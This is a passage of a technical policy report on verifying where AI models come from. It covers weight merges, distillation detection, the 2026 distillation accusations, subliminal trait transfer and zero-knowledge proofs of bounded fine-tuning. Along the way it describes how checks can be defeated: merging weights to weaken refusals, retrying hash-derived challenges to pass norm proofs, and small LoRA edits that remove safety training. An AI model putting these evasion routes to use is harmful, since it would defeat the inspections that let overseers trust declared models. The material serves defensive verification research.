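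One possible rule assigns a merge to whichever parent supplied more than half of it. But a share of the weights doesn't measure influence. If A differs from the common base by 1 unit and U differs by 10 units, then 30 percent of U moves the merge 3 units away from the base, while 70 percent of A moves it only 0.7. The share may also vary between layers, as in NeuralPipe, where some layers come entirely from one parent. Merges can be repeated too, so if the 70/30 model counts as A, the company can merge it 70/30 with another undeclared model, which leaves 49 percent of A. A third round leaves 34 percent.

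A stricter rule would cover a merge only if every parent is on the register, so the company would have to declare U first. This rule is easier to apply, but it could still cover a merge that is less safe than its parents. For example, if the register lists a base model and a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, someone could use task arithmetic to take 150 percent of the base's weights and subtract 50 percent of the safer version's. The result may be less inclined to refuse than either parent.

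The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with merges for a narrower purpose, adding up the computation behind a model. The Commission counts all the computation that went into the combined weights, whatever their shares, so U's computation counts in full even at a 30 percent share.

The safest course is to list the merged model by its own recipe, as with compressed copies. The recipe would consist of the parents' hashes, the merging method, each parent's share in every matrix and any random seed. An inspector would need access to every parent to repeat the merge. The merged model would also need its own safety tests.

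If the company refuses to hand over U but admits to the 70/30 split, the inspector can calculate U from the other two models:

U = (merge − 0.7 × A) / 0.3

In the earlier example, with C as U, this gives (4.9, 4.3), exactly C's weights. For a real model, rounding would make the reconstruction slightly inexact, but the inspector could run the reconstructed model to test what the undeclared parent can do.

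## Models distilled from rivals, where no weights are shared

The arithmetic that recovers a merge's missing parent fails for a distilled model, because distillation doesn't mix the teacher's weights into the student's. A company can distil a rival's model without having a copy of it, by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers.

### Training on probabilities or on text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

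D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. For three tokens with teacher probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and student probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D is about 0.085.

An outsider who pays to use a model rarely gets the full list. What arrives is text, in which the software has already picked one token at each step. The student then learns to make that text likely, by reducing the loss

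L = −ln q(v)

for each token v that appears. In the example, L is 0.693 when the first token appears, 1.204 for the second and 1.609 for the third. These occur 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, so the average is 0.887. That is D plus 0.802, and the 0.802 depends only on the teacher's probabilities. The student can't change it, so reducing the average L is the same as reducing D. Sampled text gives the student the same target as the full probabilities, with more noise, and the student needs more examples to reach it.

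The teacher's weights appear in neither formula. The student starts from its own weights, and many different sets of weights produce nearly the same outputs, so Zhu and colleagues' independence test would not detect the distillation even if the student imitated the teacher perfectly.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got access through resellers.

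| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns through account records, including IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

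Records like these can show who asked the questions and what they wanted, but not which answers went into training or how much those answers affected the resulting models. Anthropic doesn't report examining those models. It published totals and an example prompt but not the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution as they could check the Pangu accusation. Anthropic also has an interest beyond its own losses, since it supports American export controls on chips and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

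OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

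The broadest accusation came in September, in a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The US agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. They allege that the six extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They also link specific models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

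Some details need checking. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly. These entries don't refute the general charge, but they would be a weak basis for ruling that one named model descends from another.

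The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to subtly alter their models' replies when they suspect distillation. Both measures depend on what a company can see of its own customers' activity. An inspector would also want evidence from the student model, which could in principle be obtained because the accused companies have released the weights of many of their models.

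### Agreement on the next token

The simplest behavioural test compares how two models continue the same text. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send up to 3,000 short random prompts to a suspect model and its suspected parent, and count how often the two produce the same next token. They then measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They report a relationship only if the suspected parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

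Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights each. Between 90 and 95 percent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. The examiner only needs to be able to send prompts, and doesn't need the weights or training data.

Asking more questions made the test's positive results less reliable, because a larger sample also makes the test more sensitive to small differences in agreement that may be due to similar training data. Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the suspect on 58 percent of prompts and the best control agrees on 55 percent. With 1,000 prompts, chance would produce a lead this large about 9 percent of the time, so the lead does not count as significant. With 3,000 prompts, the figure is about 1 percent, and the same lead counts as significant.

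*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear failure of this kind. Two Pythia research models, trained separately on nearly the same text but with duplicates removed for one of them, agreed on 79.8 percent of prompts. A real fine-tune of one of them agreed with its parent on only 77.1 percent. The test gave the two independent models a p-value of about 0.00001, so they would have been classified as related.

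The choice of controls is therefore crucial. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55 percent on one set of models and below 10 percent on a more varied set. To test for distillation, an examiner would need controls trained on the same public data as the teacher but never on its answers. Such models may be hard to find now that AI-written text is common on the web.

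### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test needs no control models. Developers normally shuffle their training examples, and a finished model retains slightly more from the later ones than from the earlier ones. The model's owner can run those examples through a suspect model, record the likelihood it assigns to each, and compute the rank correlation between likelihood and position in the training order. That order is random with respect to an independent model, so the expected correlation is zero, however similar the two training sets were. As with the permutation test, this randomness makes the p-value exact.

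The correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become statistically clear over enough examples. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was around 10^−8 or lower in all but six cases. The test also exposed a labelling mistake. A widely used Pythia model was documented as trained on the deduplicated data, but its memorization matched the training order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^−60.

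This works well for a hidden fine-tune behind a chat service if the owner can produce its ordered training data. A distilled student is a harder case because it was never trained on the teacher's examples in that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test any distilled students.

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a version that works on text alone, by checking whether phrases in the text match later training examples more often than earlier ones. With 640,000 tokens written by a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30, too high to count as evidence. With 19.2 million tokens, it was about 0.0003. An inspector who could read a developer's training data might use this version to show that much of it came from a particular teacher. The teacher's owner would have to disclose the order of the teacher's training data, though the researchers suggest that part of it, such as the order of the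 Wikipedia articles, might be enough.

### Identifying the teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, address distillation directly. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how well the student predicts them, using the average loss L per token. A low loss alone is misleading, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. They therefore also measure the loss of a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation, and compute

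score = (reference's loss) − (student's loss)

Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.90 under the reference and 0.60 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.45 and 0.40. The student predicts B's answers better, but its improvement over the reference is much larger on A's answers (a score of 0.30) than on B's (0.05), so the method picks A.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small student models on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved on mathematics tests. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the correct one for all 19 students. Using the student's loss without a reference gave the correct teacher for only two. In one series of experiments, the teacher could be identified after 32 training examples.

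The method also correctly identified R1, DeepSeek's model, as the teacher of seven public distilled models, this time from ten candidates. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and the students had learned from that reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues hid the reasoning and used only R1's final answers, the method got none of the seven right. This is a serious limitation in disputes about closed models, many of which show users only a final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

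All these experiments assumed that the true teacher was among the candidates. An accused company would dispute that, so Rawat and colleagues also tried to determine whether any candidate was the teacher. They set a minimum gap between the two highest scores, using students whose teachers they knew.

| Students tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| New students of teachers used to set the minimum | 63 of 76 |
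| Students of a teacher not used to set it | 46 of 76 |
| New students of R1, with the minimum set on other R1 students | 26 of 28 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 46 out of 76, or 61 percent, is a poor result. An inspector who newly suspects a teacher would be in roughly the same position, with no other known students of that teacher to set the minimum. The gap depends heavily on the teacher. For students of Llama 3.3, which writes no long reasoning, the gap was so small that the full statistical test detected only one in seven.

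Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to disputed models. The best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was R1, which DeepSeek released between Alibaba's preview of QwQ and the final version. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview were among the best matches for R1. The researchers also found that o1 uses unusual characters and that students trained on its answers inherit a preference for them. R1 showed this preference with a measured gap of 0.94, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for students known to have learned from o1. The difference may be so large partly because the reference available for R1, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, was poor. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

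The method assumes at most one teacher, whereas the American agencies allege that DeepSeek used twelve. It is also unclear which model the method would pick if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them. Evasion is another gap in this research. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't adapt its model to the test, and *Stemma* (2026), another test based on a suspect model's answers, assumes that the developer doesn't know the specific questions.

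Some researchers examine the student model's internals instead. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports up to 94 percent accuracy in detecting distillation from how mixture-of-experts models route tokens to their experts, a pattern that students apparently acquire from their teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the student's weights but not the teacher's.

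### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a student model's training data may not reveal what the student learned from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect they call subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

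Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation shows why this would help. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + τ, where the weight difference τ is small. For a given training text, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jτ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJτ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and τ is

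τ · (ηJᵀJτ) = η × |Jτ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the step moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at least not away from them. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait, since the step may change some weights in the wrong direction. If the student had started from different random weights, the same weight would do a different job in each model and the argument would fail.

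Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with LoRA, a common method that trains only a compact weight difference, raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. When they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the figure fell to about 13 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

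Subliminal learning works best between models that share a base, and comparing their weights would already link them. Rival companies usually start from different bases, but hidden transfer between their models is still possible. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues report passing biases between model families using a dataset of concise answers. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. Someone reading the training data can sometimes tell that a teacher model wrote it, but can't establish that the student learned only what the text appears to teach.

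### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

Companies also train on each other's outputs openly. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen weights, some on Llama weights and some on weights it had trained from scratch. Its documentation also describes using Qwen models to write training data. Chang, Shah and colleagues used these records in *Models don't have passports* (August 2026) to test how well two fingerprints reflect ancestry.

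The company VAIL computes the behavioural fingerprint by running fixed text through a model, fitting a linear approximation to the output scores and recording the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches its input. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues used this fingerprint to find the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159 and counted how many were Qwen models. They did the same with a weight fingerprint from Cisco, using the 15 nearest models in a catalogue of 184.

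| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 28.1 percent (27 models) | 20.9 percent (22 models) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 20.4 percent (10 models) | 11.9 percent (9 models) |
| Llama weights | 3.9 percent (9 models) | 0.0 percent (6 models) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *14.9 percent* | *12.0 percent* |

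Both fingerprints put the groups in the expected order, and an ordering this clear would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.00002 and 0.00001). In the middle row, NVIDIA's own models were no closer to Qwen in weights than the average catalogue entry, but they were somewhat closer in behaviour. Training on text written by Qwen models, a form of distillation, could produce that pattern.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from only ten models, whose Qwen shares range from 1 to 38 percent, and four of them belong to one series, Nemotron Nano v2. Chang and colleagues say they can't separate the influence of training data from chance or from differences between the two catalogues and fingerprints. The Llama-based models may also have learned from Qwen's text, yet their share was far below average.

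The figures are group averages and would be a poor guide to any single model. Among the models built on Qwen weights, the behavioural share ranged from 0 to 54 percent, so at least one had no Qwen model among its 100 nearest neighbours. The authors all work for Cisco or VAIL and were testing those firms' own tools. Both firms stand to gain if customers decide they need to check where their models came from.

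### Cisco's definition of descent

Cisco has also tried to define when one model descends from another, in its Model Provenance Constitution. It bases the definition on a causal chain of weight derivation. Two models are linked if they are identical, if one was trained starting from the other's weights, distilled from the other, or made from it by a mechanical change such as quantization or merging, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Models are not linked merely because they share an architecture, a tokenizer or a training set, or because they are different sizes in the same family.

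Under this definition, Chang and colleagues count "formal distillation" as descent, but not training on synthetic data (text written by another model). The definition excludes synthetic data because developers use it so widely that counting it could link most recent models to each other, and a security team tracing a flaw would then have to investigate all of them. Cisco lists synthetic data among the questions that may require revisions.

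The boundary of formal distillation is unclear. The term could cover only students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, or also those trained on its written output.

| What the student learns from | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | Descent | Descent |
| R1's written answers, in models that DeepSeek released as R1 distillations | No descent | Descent |
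| Answers obtained through a rival's paid service | No descent | Descent |
| A large dataset that includes some text written by Qwen | No descent | Descent, unless the rule sets a minimum share |
| Number sequences from a teacher that loves cats | No descent | Descent |
| A teacher's grades for the student's own answers | No descent | Probably no descent |

The narrow reading excludes models whose own makers call them distillations, and it would exclude most of what the American companies complain about, since their accusations concern answers collected as text. A developer could also get around it easily by asking the same question many times and estimating the probabilities from the answers. If a teacher picks a token with probability 0.7, the token's frequency over 10,000 repetitions will usually be within one percentage point of that. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed far fewer repetitions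 to rank texts by likelihood. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true ranking after one sample per text and 0.92 after sixteen.

Under the broad reading, distillation and training on synthetic data are the same activity, so the exclusion has no effect. Setting a minimum share of the training data could restore it, but any figure would be arbitrary. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher from 32 examples, while a developer might use millions of synthetic examples only to teach a model a file format. Neither reading clearly covers grading, which can shape a student without giving it any text to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for grading.

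It's also hard to see why a definition based on the derivation of weights should include students trained on full probabilities and exclude the others, since no weights pass from teacher to student in any of these cases.

Cisco's standard of evidence limits the definition further. It accepts the developer's own documentation, verification of the weights, or third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited, and it treats doubtful pairs as unrelated. Verifying the weights can't reveal distillation, so if a developer doesn't disclose its teacher model, Cisco will usually treat the two models as unrelated unless outsiders produce such an analysis. Cisco chose this default because a false accusation can have immediate legal consequences. That is reasonable for a licence dispute, but a treaty that adopted the same default would reward developers for concealing distillation.

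A treaty could avoid the problem by never letting a distilled student inherit its teacher's permission. The student would need its own entry and its own safety tests, whether it learned from probabilities, answers or grades. Developers would also have to record every model whose output they used in training, with hashes of the data they collected. Behavioural tests are good enough to help check this record. If a student matched a teacher that its developer had not listed, an inspector could ask to see the training data before accusing anyone.

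## Proofs that a fine-tuned model stayed within declared limits

A company that fine-tunes a declared model could give an inspector the weights from before and after, and the inspector could subtract one set from the other to measure the change. If the weights are secret, the inspector can't do this, and limits on changes to declared models must be enforced another way.

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose using zero-knowledge proofs to show that fine-tuning stayed within an agreed limit. The fine-tuner publishes commitments to the base and new weights, along with a proof that the difference between them is within the limit. The inspector can verify this without seeing any weights. In their example of a violation, a cloud company has permission to make only a narrow kind of update to a model but secretly rewrites entire layers. The proof covers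 only the weights the company committed to, so the inspector must separately confirm that the company is running those weights.

### Limits on norm, rank and sparsity

A model's weights come in matrices, and a policy can set a separate limit for each one. Write W₀ for a matrix in the base model, W* for the same matrix after fine-tuning, and Δ = W* − W₀ for the weight difference. Shang and Chen consider three kinds of limit:

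- A norm limit requires ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It restricts the total size of the change, however many weights share it.
- A rank limit requires rank(Δ) ≤ r. A matrix has rank r or less if it is the sum of r matrices that each come from multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers.
- A sparsity limit requires that at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

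Rank limits suit LoRA fine-tuning because LoRA makes low-rank updates to weight matrices. To make a rank-8 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the fine-tuner trains a 4096 × 8 matrix A and an 8 × 4096 matrix B, then adds their product AB to the base weights. Together, A and B contain 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

The table below compares some changes to a matrix of this size. The last row assumes a typical weight magnitude of about 0.02.

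| Change | Norm | Rank | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight raised by 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight raised by 0.001 | 4.1 | 1 | 16.8 million |
| Rank-8 LoRA update | Varies | 8 | Nearly all |
| Highest exponent bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1 | 1 |
| All hidden units shuffled | About 116 | Nearly 4,096 | Nearly all |

A rank or sparsity limit alone would allow the flipped bit, which could wreck the model, so a sensible policy would add a norm limit. Shuffling the hidden units changes the hash and would also exceed any reasonable rank, sparsity or norm limit, but honest fine-tuners have no reason to do it.

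### Proving a rank limit

The rank proof turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) becomes

2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)

The polynomial splits into a factor in X and a factor in Y because the matrix has rank 1. In general, Δ has rank r or less exactly when its polynomial is a sum of r such products, f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y). The protocol goes as follows:

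1. The fine-tuner commits to the polynomials of W₀ and W* and to the factors f₁, g₁, …, fᵣ, gᵣ.
2. The verifier picks random values x and y from a set of about 2^256 numbers.
3. The fine-tuner gives the values of the committed polynomials at that point, with proofs that they match the commitments.
4. The verifier checks that the value for W* minus the value for W₀ equals f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y).

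Suppose the fine-tuner has changed the 6 in the example to a 7, which raises the rank to 2, but still claims the factors above. At x = 5 and y = 7, the factors give 17 × 15 = 255, while the real polynomial gives 290, so the verifier rejects the proof. A cheat succeeds only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the two polynomials agree. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the chance of this is below 2^−243.

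Rounding is a more practical problem. When a fine-tuner adds a LoRA update to 16-bit weights, the computer rounds each sum, so the actual difference is AB plus a rounding error in each entry. For example, suppose a number format keeps one decimal place, and a rank-1 update with rows (0.13, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.52) is added to a base matrix with rows (1.0, 2.0) and (3.0, 4.0). The new weights round to 1.1, 2.3, 3.3 and 4.5, so the difference has rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5) and has rank 2. In a large matrix the rounding errors follow no simple pattern, so a genuine rank-8 update will generally have a rank far above 8 after rounding and fail the test.

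The simplest solution is to leave the update unmerged. If the fine-tuner keeps A and B in a separate file, an inspector can check the base file by its hash, and the dimensions of A and B limit the rank. A cryptographic proof then adds little except secrecy for A and B. A fine-tuner who wants to merge could store the sums with enough digits to be exact, though this would make the model larger. A policy could also allow a low-rank change plus a remainder with a limited norm. Shang and Chen list mixed-precision updates among the problems they leave open.

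### Proving a sparsity limit

To prove that at most k weights have changed, the fine-tuner commits to the change in each weight and to a list that marks each changed weight with a 1 and every other weight with a 0. The fine-tuner then proves that the list contains at most k ones and that the committed change is zero wherever the list has a 0.

The verifier still has to check for undeclared changes. It picks a random number for each weight, and the fine-tuner proves that the real differences, each multiplied by its random number and then added up, give the same total as the declared changes do. Suppose the real difference is (0, 3, 0, −2) but the fine-tuner declares only (0, 3, 0, 0). With random numbers 4, 1, 7 and 5, the totals are −7 and 3, and the mismatch reveals the undeclared change. If the random numbers are drawn from a set of 2^256, the chance of missing an undeclared change is only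 1 in 2^256.

### An error in the norm proof

The norm test also uses random numbers, but here they are only signs. For each of m tests, a random pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every weight. The fine-tuner multiplies each entry of Δ by its sign and adds up the results to get a number called a projection:

z = ±Δ₁ ± Δ₂ ± … ± Δₙ

If Δ has just two entries, 3 and 4, the projection is 7, 1, −1 or −7 with equal probability. The average of z² is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, which equals 3² + 4². This works for any number of entries, so the projections contain information about the norm. The fine-tuner commits to each projection and proves that it is correct and no larger than a threshold τ in size. The appendix to the paper uses

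m = 4 ln(1/δ) / ε², rounded up

τ = ε × √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where δ is the probability of error that the verifier is willing to accept.

To justify the threshold, Shang and Chen use Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|z| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2‖Δ‖²))

This is an upper bound on the chance that a projection exceeds t. With t = τ, it correctly shows that a fine-tuner who respects the limit will pass all m tests with probability at least 1 − δ. To show that a fine-tuner who exceeds the limit will fail, the proof needs a lower bound on the same chance. The appendix instead puts P(|z| ≤ τ) on the left of the inequality, as if the formula were an upper bound on the chance of a small projection. The current version of the paper still contains this error.

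With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give 19 projections and a threshold of about 4.06. According to the theorem, a difference with a norm above 1.34 should pass at most 1 percent of the time. But when a change is spread over many weights, its projections are approximately normally distributed with standard deviation ‖Δ‖. At a norm of 1.5, each projection has about a 0.7 percent chance of exceeding 4.06 in magnitude, so the change passes about 88 percent of the time. A change that raises a single weight by 4 always passes, because every projection is then exactly 4 or −4.

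This also casts doubt on one of the paper's experiments. Shang and Chen ran the norm test on 500 differences with a norm of 1.5ε, spread evenly over the weights, and report that it rejected 498. With their settings (40 projections and δ = 0.005), the published formulas predict about 63 rejections. The prototype may apply a different rule from the one in the paper.

The test is easy to repair. Since the average of z² is ‖Δ‖², the verifier can require a proof about the average of all the squared projections, and accept if

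(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²) / m ≤ 1.5ε²

With the original 19 projections, this rule catches a spread-out difference of norm 1.5ε about 86 percent of the time, but it also rejects about 7 percent of honest differences exactly at the limit. With 80 projections, both error rates fall below 1 percent. The single weight raised by 4 always fails when ε = 1, because its average is 16. The number of projections also no longer depends on ε. In the original formula it does, so measuring the weights in different units would change the number of tests.

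Nobody should generate the random signs until the fine-tuner has committed to the weights, because a fine-tuner who knew them in advance could choose an enormous change whose projections are all zero. The prototype derives its random choices by hashing earlier messages, so it doesn't need a live inspector. But then a fine-tuner who fails can alter one weight slightly, get new signs and try again, and at a 1 percent error rate about a hundred attempts should be enough to pass. A live inspector can prevent this by choosing the signs. Without one, the repaired test would need roughly 1,500 projections to make cheating hopeless, or about 2.5 megabytes per matrix at the prototype's proof sizes. Retrying isn't a problem for the rank and sparsity proofs because their error probabilities are already negligible.

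One version of the paper, however, defines the limit by the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch any vector. Random signs measure the sum-of-squares norm defined above, which can be much larger. A 4096 × 4096 matrix with 0.1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of 0.1 but a sum-of-squares norm of 6.4. A treaty would have to specify which norm it limits.

### Are structured limits necessary?

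Shang and Chen also argue that short proofs are possible only for changes with some structure. Their theorem concerns a model with n weights, of which a fixed share, less than a quarter, may change in any way. A single-message proof that is secure even against someone with unlimited computing power must then have a length proportional to n.

The argument uses a known result about communication. Alice and Bob each have a list of n numbers and want to know whether the lists differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. If only Alice may send a message, its length must be proportional to n. Shang and Chen reason that a short proof would let her send a shorter message. She would treat her list as the base model, produce a proof and send it to Bob, who would check it against his own list.

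This argument has a gap, because Alice needs both models to produce the proof but doesn't know Bob's list. The theorem may still be true, but the published sketch doesn't establish it.

Even a correct theorem would have little practical effect, because real systems only need to resist attackers with limited computing power. Groth16, a widely used general-purpose proof system, can prove any limit that a computer can check, and its proofs are tiny. Its drawback is the time it takes to produce them. Shang and Chen compared it with their own methods on one 4096 × 4096 matrix:

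| Method | Size of proof | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit, 40 projections | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 seconds |
| Rank limit, r = 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 seconds |
| Sparsity limit, k = 100 | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 seconds |
| Norm limit with Groth16 | 192 bytes | 3.2 ms | About 11 hours |

### Results for GPT-2

Shang and Chen tested the complete system on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA on Wikipedia text. They set a rank limit of 8 for the attention matrices, a norm limit of 3.0 for the feed-forward matrices and a sparsity limit of 200 for the embedding table.

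| Part of GPT-2 | Matrices | Size of proof | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 minutes |
| Feed-forward | 24 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 minutes |
| Embedding table | 1 | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12 seconds |
| Total | 73 | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 minutes |

Sending the full weight difference would have taken 216 megabytes and revealed it to the verifier. All 48 attention matrices passed with a rank limit of 8 and failed with a limit of 4. The paper reports their "effective rank", a measure that normally ignores very small components, as exactly 8. The polynomial test doesn't ignore those components, so an effective rank of 8 doesn't show that merged 16-bit weights would pass.

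The timings come from a Python prototype that only simulates the polynomial commitments. They show how the work grows with the size of the matrix, but a secure implementation could have quite different timings. If it matched the prototype's 29 seconds for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, rank proofs for a model with seven billion weights would take about 3.3 hours on one processor core, and the work could be split across many cores.

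To use real polynomial commitments of the type simulated, somebody must also generate a set of public numbers from a secret and then delete the secret. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Rival states would probably have to generate the numbers jointly, so that no state ever held the whole secret, or use an alternative that needs no secret but has larger proofs.

### Small weight differences and large changes in behaviour

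A proof that Δ is small doesn't show that the model still behaves in much the same way. Shang and Chen acknowledge this and recommend combining their proofs with tests of behaviour. In mathematical terms, the best that a norm limit can provide is

change in output ≤ L × ‖Δ‖

where L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its weights. In a deep network, L can be enormous. If each of 32 layers could double a disturbance from the layer before, L would be about four billion, and the inequality would be true but useless.

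A small change in a model's output probabilities can determine whether it refuses a dangerous request. Suppose the model assigns a 51 percent probability to beginning its answer with a refusal and 49 percent to beginning with instructions. If the software always picks the likelier option, a shift of two percentage points makes the answer begin with instructions, and the rest follows from that beginning. Small edits to the weights can remove a model's safety training.

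Shang and Chen suggest choosing limits by experiment. A regulator would run the intended kind of fine-tuning several times, measure the norm of the changes and set ε at two or three times the usual norm. The rank limit would be between one and two times the LoRA rank. They argue that such limits restrict attackers, who usually need larger or more complicated changes than ordinary fine-tuners do. That may be true of some hidden flaws. But someone removing a model's refusals can use the same LoRA software, at the same rank, as someone teaching it legal vocabulary, so limits that allow the legal training will often allow the removal of refusals too.

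A treaty should measure every derivative against the declared model rather than its immediate predecessor, because small updates can add up to a large change. Ten rank-8 updates can produce a change of rank 80, and 512 can produce any change to a 4096 × 4096 matrix. To accept proofs that a derivative stayed within the limit, the treaty's register would also need a suitable cryptographic commitment for each declared model alongside its ordinary hash, because the proof protocols can't work efficiently from a SHA-256 digest of the file.

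### Proving every training step

A regulator could ask about the fine-tuning process instead of limiting its result. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a model came from a stated base model through a declared training process.

Before training starts, the fine-tuner publishes the hash of the base model, a commitment to the training data, and the hash of a document that fixes the method, including the LoRA rank and learning rate. The record for each training example includes its source, licence and category. At each step, the fine-tuner proves that the examples came from the committed data and that the weights changed as the declared method requires. The fine-tuner then combines the proofs for all steps into one, and can also prove that training stayed within quotas, such as at most 600 medical examples in each pass through the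 data, without revealing which examples were used.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Akgül and colleagues had to train with rounded arithmetic and approximate some functions. This raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 percent. On a server with several GPUs, proving one training step on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Doubling the text length raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. At rank 8, a single pass through 200,000 examples of the original length, with 64 per step, would take about 15 hours to prove if the steps were proved one after another. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. When the team deliberately altered the learning rate during training, the proof failed immediately.

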